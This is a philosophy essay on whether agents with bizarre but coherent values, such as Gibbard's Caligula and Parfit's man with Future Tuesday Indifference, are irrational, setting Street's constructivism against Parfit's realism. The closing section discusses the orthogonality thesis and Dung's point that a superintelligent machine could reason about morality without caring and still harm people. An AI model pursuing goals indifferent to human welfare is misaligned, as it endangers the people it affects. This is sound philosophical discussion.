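If a standard is supposed to hold for every rational agent, it is fair to test it on agents who are very unlike us. Street uses the name "ideally coherent eccentrics" for imagined agents who have cruel or bizarre values but no false beliefs or inconsistencies. The stamp collector is a mild example. Philosophers have argued more about two others, one who values torture above everything and one who doesn't care what will happen to him on Tuesdays.

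### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, argues against Korsgaard using an agent who values torture, whom he names Caligula after the Roman emperor. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, spells out what it means to call Caligula coherent. Caligula knows that torture hurts, and that other people will condemn him for it and punish him if they can. He can also imagine many other ways to amuse himself. After considering all this, he still judges that he has most reason to torture people.

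The man who ignores Tuesdays comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984). He cares a great deal about pleasure and pain, and he cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows beforehand that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the person it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar.

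Parfit allows that people can have reasons to choose the worse of two pains, such as wanting to do penance or toughen themselves up, or believing that great suffering brings wisdom. But the man with what Parfit calls Future Tuesday Indifference prefers the agony only because it will be on a Tuesday, which Parfit says is no reason at all.

Street can't agree, because on her view, as Walden describes it, someone who can coherently and self-consciously remain indifferent to pain on Tuesdays or to other people's suffering has no reason to avoid the pain or relieve the suffering.

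### Visitors from another planet

Street accepts this result and thinks it is less shocking than it looks. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that we call these agents irrational because we haven't imagined them in enough detail. We picture a human being with one strange preference and assume that it would conflict with his other attitudes, as it usually would in a real human being. A human torturer probably wants company, fears revenge and has sometimes felt pity, so Street can say that he is mistaken by his own standards.

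A Caligula without any such values would lack most of what human beings have in common. Hopster quotes Street's conclusion that this Caligula would look "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being". The rest of us would have good reason to stop him, even though he would have no reason to change.

Street treats the Tuesday case similarly. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post written in reply, she distinguishes two ways of imagining it. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges the agonising operation, and on Tuesday he does everything he can to get out of it. He is at war with himself, like the Russian nobleman who ties the hands of his older self. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week, and his fault on Monday may be cruelty to that agent rather than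 irrationality.

Alternatively, his attitude may stay the same all week, including on Tuesdays. Street calls this man Indy. Some odd evolutionary history has enabled him to detach himself from pain one day in seven, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it seems quite sensible of him to have his operations on Tuesdays.

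Indy's choice seems sensible, however, because he differs from the man Parfit described. Parfit thinks that nobody is irrational for liking or disliking a sensation, whether a cold shower or the squeak of chalk. He does think it irrational to want, for no further reason, sensations that you will intensely dislike at the time. Indy won't dislike his sensations, so Parfit could agree that Indy's choice isn't irrational.

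The blog post illustrates the difference by imagining Indy in a dungeon without a calendar. He could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain, so his preferences may be about how he will feel rather than the date. To test whether he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, we need a case in which he would mind pain on Tuesday as much as on any other day. Suppose he must choose between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. The Wednesday session would make him suffer moderately. The Tuesday session would make him suffer intensely, and its operators would first convince him that it was Wednesday so that he couldn't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. Choosing Tuesday would mean accepting much worse suffering because of its date, and he would no longer seem sensible.

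Street can say that an Indy who chooses Tuesday is still coherent. But once he is in agony in the machine, he thinks he has every reason to want it to stop. That judgement depends on his false belief that it is Wednesday, and on Street's theory a judgement must be one he would still make if he knew the facts. So she would have to say that his agony gives him no reason to want it to stop, because it is really Tuesday. She could avoid this by counting his hatred of the pain among his values, but then his values conflict and he is no longer an ideally coherent eccentric.

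### Too many reasons and too few

On Street's theory, Caligula seems to have a reason that nobody could have. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* pairs this objection with the opposite one, that the theory leaves people without reasons they obviously have. Suppose you could save a drowning child without giving anything up. If nothing in your values supports saving the child, it is unclear how, on this theory, you could have any reason to do so.

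The same paper also raises a problem about incoherent people. Suppose you judge, with both thoughts clearly in mind, that you ought to have the soup and not the salad, and that you ought to have the salad and not the soup. Street holds that nobody can genuinely make judgements that conflict so openly, so neither gives you a reason. She usually settles conflicts by asking which judgement is more deeply yours, but few people would hold either of these deeply. It seems to follow that you have no reason to choose either dish, even though both are cheap and nourishing.

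You do judge that you ought to have lunch, but Street's instrumental principle covers only *necessary* means, and you could have lunch without having the soup. If she extended it to any means that would achieve your end, you would have some reason to kill yourself to get rid of your hunger pangs, even if you firmly judged that you had none. She can still say that you have a reason to have either the soup or the salad, which is probably enough for the lunch case but doesn't help with the child.

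Hopster tries to recover some objectivity without giving up Street's theory. Realists say a moral judgement is objective if its truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Hopster suggests that the more varied the standpoints a judgement follows from, the more objective it is, and calls this property standpoint-invariance. Humans share most of their evolutionary history and many of their needs, so a good many judgements should follow from nearly every human standpoint. In one example, Laura orders bluefin tuna, and Louis thinks nobody should, because the species is endangered. If Laura cares about endangered species but hasn't made the connection, Louis can show her that her own values count against her order.

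Hopster thinks ordinary people also treat objectivity as a matter of degree. Psychologists have asked people whether, when two others disagree, at least one of them must be mistaken. In a 2013 study by Wright and two colleagues, participants treated the acceptability of abortion in the first three months as objective in 15 per cent of cases, compared with between 60 and 85 per cent for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. Sarkissian and colleagues found in 2011 that people are less inclined to say someone must be mistaken when a disagreement involves very different ways of life, such as those of beings from outer space.

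If Caligula is as alien as Street says, people might not call him mistaken either. Hopster admits that nobody has tested this. If someone did, we would learn what people think about Caligula, which a realist could call irrelevant.

Standpoint-invariance is more useful for criticising actual tyrants than imagined ones. The historical Caligula had a reputation for killing on a whim, and nothing suggests that he was well informed or reflective, so he may well have been wrong by his own standards. Gibbard's imagined Caligula, as described, falls outside the range of standpoints among which we can expect agreement. Hopster thinks it most sensible not to regard such a creature as a moral agent, but Caligula can dismiss this as the shmagent did. Hopster also concedes that such a Caligula is possible, and that there would be no ultimate ground for deciding between him and us.

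A related difficulty concerns people whose values change. Hopster considers a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now despises his old racism. On Street's theory, he was mistaken at the time only if something in his old values, together with the facts, already counted against it. If nothing did, Hopster thinks it would be peculiar for the man to criticise his earlier self for not seeing a reason. But such a man might naturally say that he had been completely wrong, and that nothing he cared about then could have shown him so. Street has to explain away this judgment, which a realist can accept.

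### Agony is agony on any day

Hume argued that a desire can't be contrary to reason because it can't be false. Parfit answers that we have reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, so a desire can also be criticised for giving us no good reason to act. In his view, our reasons usually come from features of the thing we want. You read a book because it is witty, and you help someone because he needs help. Parfit repeats the point in Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), saying that most good reasons for acting come from our reasons for having our desires. If so, it is irrational to want something that is in no way worth wanting, and more irrational to want something worth avoiding.

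Parfit allows that many odd things can be worth wanting. He takes from Nagel the example of smuggling some parsley to the moon and calls it an excellent whim, though he thinks putting parsley in the sea would be a poor one. He also defends couples who supposedly leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy, since they may want their lives to end at the best point. So the Tuesday man's oddness is not why Parfit calls him irrational.

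In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit used the idea behind the Tuesday case to argue against every theory that bases reasons on desires.

1. Suppose that you face a period of agony. You know all the relevant facts and have thought about them carefully, but you have no desire to avoid it, and it won't frustrate anything else you want.
2. If all reasons depend on desires, you have no reason to want to avoid this agony.
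3. (Contested.) Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, because of what agony is like.
4. So some reasons don't depend on desires.

The third step is hard to deny. It seems more certain than any general theory of reasons, and it does not rely on morality or on strange facts about the universe. It also explains what is wrong with the Tuesday man. Agony on a Tuesday will be just as bad and just as much his, so he has the same reason to avoid it as on any other day.

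His attitude also resembles more familiar ones. Parfit imagines a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as a week and a half. Nobody draws the line exactly there, but many people put off going to the dentist and suffer more later.

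One criticism of the Tuesday man from his own standpoint is that he avoids pain on Wednesdays because of what it will feel like, and it will feel the same on Tuesday. He can reply that what he minds is pain on any day but Tuesday. Broome worried about fine distinctions of this kind. A Humean who accepts a restriction on which differences may justify a preference will find it hard to include the day of the week among them. But a Humean who agrees with Dreier that the agent's own concerns settle which differences count has to accept the Tuesday man's reply.

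Parfit's argument doesn't apply so easily to Caligula. Parfit thought it irrational to care greatly about people within a mile of your home and hardly at all about those just beyond, because the boundary is arbitrary. But he wrote in 1984 that caring about nobody else, "though deplorable, may not be irrational", and he left open whether reason requires us to care about other people's needs. In the interview, he recommended starting with reasons less controversial than ethical ones when defending truths about what we have reason to want.

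A realist can go further and argue that if Caligula's own agony is worth avoiding because of what it is like, his victims' agony is worth avoiding for the same reason. Caligula may reply that their agony isn't his, and who suffers a pain seems less obviously irrelevant than which day it falls on. So the realist also needs the premise that agony matters whoever suffers it. Most people would accept this. Caligula wouldn't, but on a realist view he can be wrong even if nothing he accepts shows that he is.

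### What each side has to accept

A Humean can explain why the third step of Parfit's argument seems so obvious. Everyone we have ever met wants to avoid agony and so, on the Humean view, has a reason to. Creatures indifferent to future agony would have left few descendants. We would therefore find the claim irresistible whether or not it held for agents with quite different desires. But this explains only why we believe the claim, and the Humean still has to say that the Tuesday man has no reason to choose the milder operation, as Street openly does.

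Street thinks realists have to accept something worse. In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Guardo sets out how Street's evolutionary argument leads to scepticism. If our values could match independent truths only by chance, we ought to conclude that most of our judgements about what matters are probably wrong. Street compares this to a lottery with a ticket for every coherent set of values, including Caligula's and those of a man who lives to count blades of grass. Realists who think they hold the winning ticket have to explain why their values would be the true ones.

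Realists can reply that we know every lottery ticket has the same chance because we know how lotteries work, whereas we have no comparable reason to think that torture was as likely as kindness to turn out worthwhile. Street will object that realists are relying on their own values to say so. They are, but we also have to use perception and reasoning to defend perception and reasoning. But Caligula can argue in the same way from his own starting point and conclude that his values are the correct ones. Realists have to accept that they might be right about him and still be unable to persuade him.

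Guardo doubts that Street can treat the threat of scepticism as a refutation, since an unattractive conclusion may be true. Guardo also questions her claim that she can prove realists wrong using only assumptions they already accept. Street thinks that reasons for belief also depend on a person's standpoint. Guardo imagines a realist called Shannon, who follows the evidence except where the conclusion would make her severely depressed, as scepticism about value would. By her own standards, Shannon needn't accept that scepticism follows, so Street can't prove her wrong from assumptions she already accepts. Guardo thinks this matters little in practice because actual realists don't reason like Shannon.

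Parfit had drawn a different conclusion from the link between reasons for caring and reasons for believing. He told *Cogito* that if there can't be truths about what we have reason to care about, there can't be reasons for belief either, and we "might as well give up both philosophy and science". Street would deny that she is giving anything up, because on her view nearly everyone still has reason to follow the evidence, just as nearly everyone has reason to avoid agony. But she can't say that Shannon ought to follow the evidence even when it depresses her.

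Parfit seems to have the better case, at least about the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Street made the man's indifference look sensible mainly by making his Tuesdays less unpleasant. But accepting Parfit's verdict means giving up on internal criticism in this case, unless a critic can find something in the man's own standpoint that commits him to avoiding the pain.

### Four ends compared

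None of the philosophers in the table discussed all four ends, so several verdicts apply a theory to a case its author didn't consider. The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is Parfit's original version, who hates the pain when it comes. The addict wants to be free of his craving and is ashamed when he gives in.

| View | Owning as many stamps as possible | Caligula's torture | Future Tuesday Indifference | A disowned addiction |
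|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | No fault | No fault | No fault at any one time | Fault, if deeper values oppose it |
| Frankfurt | Passes if wholehearted | Passes if wholehearted | Passes if wholehearted | Fails |
| Railton | Depends on what her informed self would want for her | Passes if full information leaves him unmoved | Passes if full information leaves him unmoved | Fails if his informed self would want him rid of it |
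| Smith | Must come second to helping and not interfering | Ruled out | Ruled out if Monday's choice thwarts his wishes on Tuesday | Fault, if the drug damages his capacities |
| Korsgaard | Allowed unless it leads her to wrong someone | Ruled out, if he must value everyone's humanity | He is at war with himself | He governs himself badly when he gives in |
| Velleman | Passes | Passes if his cruelty makes sense to him | Some reason to drop it, if it baffles him | Fails, unless giving in fits his idea of himself |
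| Katsafanas | Passes, if stamps are hard enough to get | Passes if he approves with full knowledge and meets resistance | Little against it, if he approves with full knowledge | Fails, because he disapproves of taking the drug |
| Parfit | Open to criticism, if she cares only about the number | Wrong, if everyone has reason to care about others' agony | Irrational | Depends on what the drug is worth |

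The addict is the easiest to criticise because he has already rejected his craving. Parfit doesn't think this rejection is decisive. People can disown a desire by mistake, as Huckleberry Finn did when he condemned his own reluctance to turn Jim in. Parfit also thinks an irrational desire can give someone a reason indirectly. A claustrophobic man who knows he is in no danger still has a reason to leave a small room, because he intensely dislikes being there. Similarly, the misery of an unsatisfied craving may give the addict some reason to take the drug, even if nothing else recommends it and he has much better reasons to refuse.

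In his remarks on achievement, Parfit says that a desire to paint a masterpiece is perfectly rational, but that a desire to stay down a cave longer than anyone else may not be. The collector's desire for as many stamps as possible seems more like the second, so he might doubt that it is rational too. If she wanted the stamps for their beauty or history, she would at least want something worth wanting, though a realist could still say that she cares about it far too much. She can understand all these criticisms and still keep bidding for stamps.

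### Intelligence and final goals

A related argument comes from work on artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal *can exist*, except where the goal is unmanageably complex or refers to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies this must hold that there is some goal that even a determined society with a million years and huge resources couldn't design a machine to pursue efficiently.

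In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers the objection that a machine far better than us at reasoning would also reason better about morality. Dung replies that the machine might answer moral questions very well without caring about the answers. Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without feeling some motivation to do it. Dung points out that, on this view, a machine without that motivation would not be making sincere moral judgements, but it could still harm people.

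Armstrong and Dung are arguing about which goals are possible, not which are rational. Parfit and Street could both agree that a brilliant machine might be indifferent to its own agony on future Tuesdays. Parfit could still call this indifference irrational, whereas Street would see nothing irrational in it if the machine were coherent.
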